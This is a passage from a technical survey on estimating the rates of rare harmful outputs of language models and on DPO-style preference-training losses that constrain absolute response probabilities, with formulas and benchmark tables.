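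Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For each of 309 requests, Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings with the same meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% under the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will answer harmfully when many people ask the same thing in their own words.

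In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied models that always chose the most likely token, so the randomness came from the prompts rather than from sampling the output. They estimated how often a random prompt would make the model output a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true values with about 4.3 billion samples, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

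One study compared importance sampling over prompts with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The best extrapolation method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different samples, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find prompts that trigger the output, which could be infeasible for some behaviours. Extrapolation doesn't need to find such prompts. The experiments covered only single-token outputs and transformers with one to four layers.

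With p as the true probability and q as the estimate, Wu and Hilton measured error as

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This is a proper scoring rule, and it penalises underestimates more heavily. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Because the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, each method's outputs were adjusted with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in a real deployment.

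Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalize underestimates relative to overestimates. They also adapt a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, so a one-in-a-million probability becomes six successive steps of one in ten. When both kinds of error were penalized about equally, their method beat the recombination method in two of three small models and nearly tied in the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method could score better because it tends to overestimate. The best estimator therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm is worse.

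### Extrapolating from small samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with each test query's probability of producing a bad response, however small. They fit a line to the ten queries with the highest probabilities and extend it to forecast the highest probability in a much larger deployment. The line relates the logarithm of the number of queries to −ln(−ln p), where p is the highest probability among those queries.

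Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability p of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under the method's assumption, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the worst of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

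Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly using the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10. The simpler method fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
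|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad response, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst query, the forecast was within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any sampled answer containing a key term, and the average error there was 0.17.

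These deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, and the queries came from the same source in both. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) extrapolates across models instead of queries. The method shifts a fine-tuned model's token scores toward and then past those of the original model, until the failure is common enough to count. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of these failure rates and extends it to estimate the fine-tuned model's rate. The paper concedes that extending such a line would normally be considered reckless, since the line already fails at points just above the range used to fit it.

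### Testing on real traffic

All these methods still need a realistic set of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) addresses this by testing new models on a uniform sample of real user traffic. On a logarithmic scale, the predicted rates of misbehaviour for OpenAI's GPT-5 series had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates after release. The simulation estimated rates more accurately than a test set of challenging prompts did for six of nine categories of disallowed content.

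Like the c-statistic, a correlation on a logarithmic scale doesn't measure calibration. If every prediction were ten times too high, the correlation would still be 0.91. The paper reports a fixed bias in its estimates, which mattered most when the true rate barely changed between models. The simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate would continue in only three of the nine cases where a category's rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, compared with eight of the 11 where it changed more.

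## Training objectives that also constrain absolute probability

Sampling a model's responses can reveal that training has shifted probability to the wrong ones, but only after the shift has happened. Developers can instead change the loss to constrain how probable each response is, as well as which response in a pair is more probable. Engineers working on search advertising faced the same choice more than a decade before DPO.

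### Ranking and click probabilities in advertising

A search engine can decide which advert to show by multiplying the probability of a click by the advertiser's bid. Suppose users click advert A 5% of the time and advert B 10% of the time, and the advertisers pay $3 per click for A and $1 for B. A earns 15 cents per showing on average and B earns 10. A model that predicts click rates of 1% for A and 10% for B puts them in the right order, but A's estimated earnings are only 3 cents per showing, so the search engine shows B.

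Thies and colleagues credit D. Sculley (2010) as the first to consider calibrated scores alongside accurate rankings. Sculley's method, combined regression and ranking, minimises

loss = α × (error on single items) + (1 − α) × (ranking error on pairs)

For clicks, the error on single items can be the log score of each forecast. The ranking error can be −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ is the model's log-odds for a clicked advert and s₂ is its log-odds for an unclicked one.

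The two parts of the objective need not conflict. If exactly one of two adverts gets a click, the log-odds that it was the first equal the difference between the adverts' own log-odds. The ranking error is therefore smallest when the scores equal the true log-odds plus any constant, and the error on single items makes that constant zero. Without the single-item error, a model could add 2 to both log-odds and predict 28% and 45% instead of 5% and 10%. Its ranking error would stay the same, but its average log score would worsen from 0.26 to 0.50. The two parts conflict when the model is too simple to represent the true click rates. It then has to lose some accuracy on one part to improve the other, and α sets how much weight each part gets.

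Menon and colleagues (2012) trained on a ranking loss and then, in a separate step, converted the scores into probabilities with a non-parametric method such as isotonic regression. Yan and colleagues (2022) returned to a two-part loss, with one part for calibration. Thies and colleagues also cite studies of recommender systems in which focusing only on prediction quality worsened calibration and left users less satisfied.

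Preference data have no absolute label comparable to a click. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the log of a response's probability relative to the reference model is r/β − log Z, and preference pairs contain no information about log Z. Language-model methods must therefore get the absolute level of probability from another source, usually the reference model.

### How a loss changes the update on one pair

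Let u be log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] and v the same quantity for the rejected response. The DPO loss is then −log σ(βu − βv). Chen, Wu and colleagues point out that any loss built from the two responses' probabilities updates the policy along the same two gradients, s₊ for the preferred response and s₋ for the rejected one. The choice of loss only sets the weights on them. With a weight of a on raising the preferred response and b on lowering the rejected one, a small step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

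preferred: a|s₊|² − b(s₊ · s₋)

rejected: a(s₊ · s₋) − b|s₋|²

DPO always sets a equal to b. In the earlier example, where both probabilities fall, s₊ has length 1, s₋ has length 1.5 and the cosine between them is 0.8, so the change is a − 1.2b for the preferred response and 1.2a − 2.25b for the rejected one. The preferred response's probability rises while the rejected one's falls only if a/b is between 1.2 and 1.875.

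Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. If ρ is the cosine and L is the length of s₋ divided by that of s₊, the band runs from ρL to L/ρ. Below it both responses lose probability, and above it both gain. The band narrows to a single point as ρ approaches 1, so when the two responses' gradients point in almost the same direction, only a small range of weightings raises the preferred response's probability while lowering the other's.

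Their remedy, reward calibration, adjusts the weights throughout training to keep a/b close to L, the midpoint of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, it multiplies DPO's weight on the preferred response by √1.5 and divides the weight on the rejected one by the same number. This changes the gradient of the loss but not its value. Estimating the gradient lengths from the model's last layers added less than half an hour to an 11-hour training run on Mistral-7B.

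The table applies several of this section's methods to the same pair, with weights relative to DPO's at the start of training.

| | Weights (a, b) | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1, 1 | −0.20 | −1.05 | +0.85 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 1, 0.95 | −0.14 | −0.94 | +0.80 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | 1, 0.75 | +0.10 | −0.49 | +0.59 |
| Reward calibration | 1.22, 0.82 | +0.24 | −0.37 | +0.61 |
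| Supervised term, same weight as DPO's | 2, 1 | +0.80 | +0.15 | +0.65 |

For pairs like this one, every correction necessarily slows the growth of the margin. DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response only if s₊ · s₋ is larger than |s₊|², and in that case any extra weight on the preferred response raises the rejected one even more. Reducing the weight on the rejected response also slows the margin's growth. Each small step therefore involves a trade-off between ranking and absolute probability, whereas in advertising a flexible enough model can get both right.

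### Supervised terms and DPO-Positive

The simplest addition is a supervised term:

loss = DPO loss − λ log π(preferred)

A supervised term pulls the policy toward the distribution of preferred responses in the data, though it holds nothing exactly fixed. If both responses in each pair are sampled from the reference model, a response y appears as the preferred one with probability 2 × π_ref(y) × w(y), where w(y) is the chance that y beats a random sample from the reference model. Since w(y) is at most 1, no response can more than double its reference probability. A policy that matched this distribution would be equivalent to picking the better of two samples, which beats the reference model at most two-thirds of the time. A heavily weighted supervised term therefore limits what preference training can achieve, unless the preferred responses come from a stronger model.

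The balance also shifts toward the supervised term during training. At β = 0.1, DPO's weight on each response starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin grows, while the supervised term's weight stays at λ. Chen, Wu and colleagues observed the result in CPO, a method that removes the reference model from the DPO loss and adds a supervised term. CPO's weights were often at or above the top of the band, and both responses became more probable.

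DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids a permanent pull by acting only when the preferred response has fallen below its reference probability:

loss = −log σ(β × [u − v − λ × max(0, −u)])

When u is positive, the objective is ordinary DPO. When u is negative, the weight on the preferred response is 1 + λ times the weight on the rejected one. In the worked example, any λ between 0.2 and 0.875 puts the pair inside the band. A larger λ raises the probabilities of both responses until the preferred one returns to its reference probability, where the extra weight no longer applies.

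Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared these methods with their own, Cal-DPO, on Pythia-2.8B, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives each method's win rate against the preferred responses in each dataset.

| | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 58.8% | 57.9% |
| CPO | 58.9% | 63.4% |
| Cal-DPO | 59.4% | 64.6% |

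Adding a supervised term to DPO lowered its win rate on both tasks, but CPO, which also has a supervised term, beat DPO on both. DPO-Positive was slightly better than DPO on summaries and slightly worse on dialogues. These differences are small enough to be noise in a test of a few hundred prompts.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They studied ORPO, which compares the odds of the two responses and normally includes a supervised term. On a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, ORPO without the term had a length-controlled win rate of 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. With the term, its win rate fell to 13.4%. Adding the term to ASFT, a related method, lowered its win rate from 16.4% to 11.4%. Evidently, more imitation during preference training can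 hurt the performance of a model that has already learned to imitate good answers.

These results are for general chat, where Shi and colleagues also found that such a term often had little effect. It helped more in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, though less than filtering the data did.

### DPO-Shift

*DPO-Shift* leaves the preferred response alone and multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f, slightly below 1:

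loss = −log σ(βu − fβv)

This method only weakens the push to lower the rejected response's probability, and doesn't hold any probability fixed. Compared with a DPO step, the preferred log-probability changes by an extra (1 − f)(s₊ · s₋), and the margin by an extra (1 − f)(s₊ · s₋ − |s₋|²). In a Llama 3 8B model after supervised fine-tuning, s₊ · s₋ was positive for 71% of test pairs, so the method usually leaves the preferred response more probable than DPO would, but with a somewhat smaller margin.

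The experiments matched this prediction. As f fell from 1 to 0.5, preferred responses in the test set became more probable and reward accuracy declined, though accuracy hardly changed while f was at least 0.9. At f = 0.95, the perplexity of preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. The typical probability of each token was therefore about 22% instead of 5%, a roughly fourfold difference that compounds with each token in a response.

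Little of that improvement appeared in the models' answers. The table gives their scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded answers out of 10.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |

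At f = 0.95, where perplexity was much lower, Llama scored slightly worse than it did after DPO, and Qwen scored the same. Some other settings did better than DPO, including f = 0.9 for Llama and schedules that changed f during training for Qwen. But with 16 settings per model, a few would probably beat DPO by chance. The lowest values of f, which protect the preferred response most, were clearly worse.

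DPO-Shift also beat DPO in direct comparisons when f was close to 1. However, the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and was instructed to favour the response closer in meaning to it. Such a test gives an advantage to a method that keeps the policy near the preferred responses, whether or not users would like its answers more.

An f above 1 puts extra pressure on the rejected response. At f = 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

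### C2-DPO

Asadi and colleagues limit how much probability can leave the pair. Their general constraint is

φ(π(preferred)) + φ(π(rejected)) = φ(π_ref(preferred)) + φ(π_ref(rejected))

where φ is any monotonic function. The right-hand side is fixed, so one response can gain only if the other loses. They prove that a policy that satisfies both the constraint and the preference loss's own optimum gives the preferred response more probability than the reference model did and the rejected response less.

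Using the logarithm for φ keeps the product of the two probabilities constant, so that u + v = 0. In practice, C2-DPO adds a penalty for breaking this rule:

loss = DPO loss + λ(u + v)²

The constraint allows any margin, because the preferred log-probability can rise by half the margin while the rejected one falls by the same amount. In principle, it need not reduce reward accuracy.

At the first step u and v are zero, so the update is the same as DPO's. The penalty takes effect once the pair has lost probability overall. It adds −2λ(u + v), a positive number, to the weight on the preferred response and subtracts the same amount from the weight on the rejected one. In the worked example, the preferred response's probability stops falling when this amount reaches about 9% of DPO's weight. At 20%, the weights are 1.2 and 0.8, and the log-probability of the preferred response rises by 0.24 while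 that of the rejected response falls by 0.36.

The choice of φ matters when responses are already likely. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, DPO gave the same loss to policy one, which mostly generated A, and policy two, which moved 96% of the probability to C. If φ is the logarithm, the penalty differs between them, because the squared sum is 10 for policy one and 85 for policy two. But policy one also violates the constraint, and no policy with its margin could satisfy it, since A would need a probability of almost 400%. If φ is the probability itself, the constraint keeps the total for A and B at 80%, which policy one satisfies exactly. Long responses have such small probabilities that the logarithmic constraint is rarely impossible to satisfy, and it suits training software that already works with log-probabilities.

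Asadi and colleagues tested C2-DPO on two datasets and three models of up to 13 billion parameters and reported better MT-Bench results than with DPO.

### Fixed targets in Cal-DPO

Cal-DPO sets a target for each response separately. It assigns a reward of ½ to every preferred response and −½ to every rejected one, and adds a squared error for each:

loss = −log σ(u − v) + (u − 1/(2β))² + (v + 1/(2β))²

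Xiao, Yuan and colleagues call this calibration, in a different sense from those described earlier. The targets set a reward gap of 1 for every pair, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that 73% of raters prefer the better response. A pair on which 51% agree gets the same targets as one on which 99% agree. The targets also leave out log Z, so they don't match the level that the RLHF objective implies.

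For small β, the preferred response cannot reach its target. A 300-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a log-probability of −67, so u can never exceed 67. At β = 0.0003, the best setting that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the target is 1,667. The squared terms then push the preferred response up and the rejected response down with strong, nearly constant force. The two pushes are equal at the start, as in DPO. If both responses lose probability, the push on the preferred one grows and the push on the rejected one shrinks, but the balance changes very slowly because the targets are so distant.

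In Xiao, Yuan and colleagues' experiments, Cal-DPO still had the intended effect on probability. The implicit reward of preferred responses kept rising under Cal-DPO but fell below zero under DPO, while the margin grew under both. A Zephyr-7B model scored 28.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, before preference training, compared with 21.8% after DPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. The researchers suggest that maths benefits because the preferred response is usually the correct answer. But SLiC, which only requires a large enough margin and doesn't constrain absolute probability, reached 33.7%, so most of the improvement over DPO may have another cause.

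### Where reward calibration helped

Chen, Wu and colleagues' reweighting affected generated text most clearly for Pythia-2.8B. DPO with reweighting had a win rate of 70.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge. The win rate was 51.4% for a method that already gave the two responses separate weights.

Their two largest benchmark gains, both on Mistral-7B, look more like recoveries from failed training runs. Reweighting raised the average score by 20 points for a method called DDRO and by 12 for DPO. Before reweighting, the DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, which is about what guessing would give. Its scores on ARC and two other benchmarks were identical to those of the DDRO model, which solved no maths problems. Reweighting brought both models' averages to about 36. Five other methods already averaged about 36 without reweighting, and it changed their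 averages by less than half a point.

The reweighting seems to add little overhead and to help prevent training runs from going badly wrong. There is less evidence that it improves runs that are already going well.

### A controlled comparison of eight losses

New losses often look better than DPO because their developers tuned them more carefully than DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore compared eight methods using the same starting models and data, and tuned each over at least six values of β and, in most cases, several learning rates. They classified the methods by score, which is either the policy's probability relative to the reference model or the odds of the response, and by whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes each score up or down separately.

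Cal-DPO counts as pointwise despite its pairwise term. At β = 0.0003, its squared terms start with a weight of about 3,300 on each response, while the pairwise term's weight never exceeds 1.

| | Type | Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
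| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

Cal-DPO had no advantage over DPO on summaries, although Xiao, Yuan and colleagues had found one. On the harder, more varied prompts of Arena-Hard, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. If the type of loss made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance one time in 70. The same split appeared with Mistral-7B. On maths problems, pairwise methods did at least as well as pointwise ones with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The choice of score made no consistent difference.

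A policy can change its scores for a prompt by reordering the responses or by shifting all the scores up or down together. Unlike a pairwise loss, a pointwise loss rewards a shared shift, even on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses capacity the model could have used on harder pairs. The gap between the two losses would then be small on easy tasks, where the model has capacity to spare, and on tasks too hard for it under either loss. Experiments on a toy problem and an analysis of real data support this explanation, but they leave open whether removing the shared shift is ever worthwhile.

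The comparison is good evidence against giving each response its own target. It is weaker evidence about DPO-Shift, C2-DPO and reward calibration, which it did not include. These methods keep a mainly pairwise loss and constrain absolute probability only as a secondary condition.

### Acceptable losses and fresh comparisons

It may also be reasonable to leave absolute probability unconstrained, because some loss of likelihood is normal when preferred responses resemble the reference model's own samples. The DPO-Shift results fit this view, since the settings that did most to prevent the loss gave the worst answers.

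Constraining absolute probability can also block a real improvement. If C is better than A, a good policy would mostly give C, but keeping the total probability of A and B at 80% keeps C at 20%. If C is harmful, 20% is far too high. The constraint preserves the probability the reference model assigns to C because the data contain no comparison that could correct it.

New comparisons supply the missing information. If a developer samples pairs of responses from policy two, 7.6% of the pairs contain one A and one C. A thousand pairs would give about 76 comparisons of A with C, and training could raise or lower C's probability according to the judge's preferences. Sampling from the reference model before training would also have worked if the developer had collected several pairs for each prompt. Half of the pairs with two different responses would have included C.

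The strongest evidence for this approach is Tang and colleagues' finding that policies trained on their own samples had higher win rates. Their experiment changed only the data, not the loss, so it is more direct evidence about the cause than most of the results for added loss terms.

Fresh sampling takes more work because the model has to generate new responses and a judge has to label them throughout training. An inaccurate judge could reward the wrong responses, and a harmful response with a probability of one in 10,000 would seldom appear in the samples. Similar responses also still interfere with each other, which is why Deng and colleagues saw some correct answers lose probability under GRPO.

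A correction to the loss could therefore still be useful alongside fresh data, particularly when the two answers being compared are nearly identical or are both refusals. The Cal-DPO experiments, the reward calibration experiments and the comparison of eight losses used only fixed datasets, and all three papers leave on-policy training to future work.
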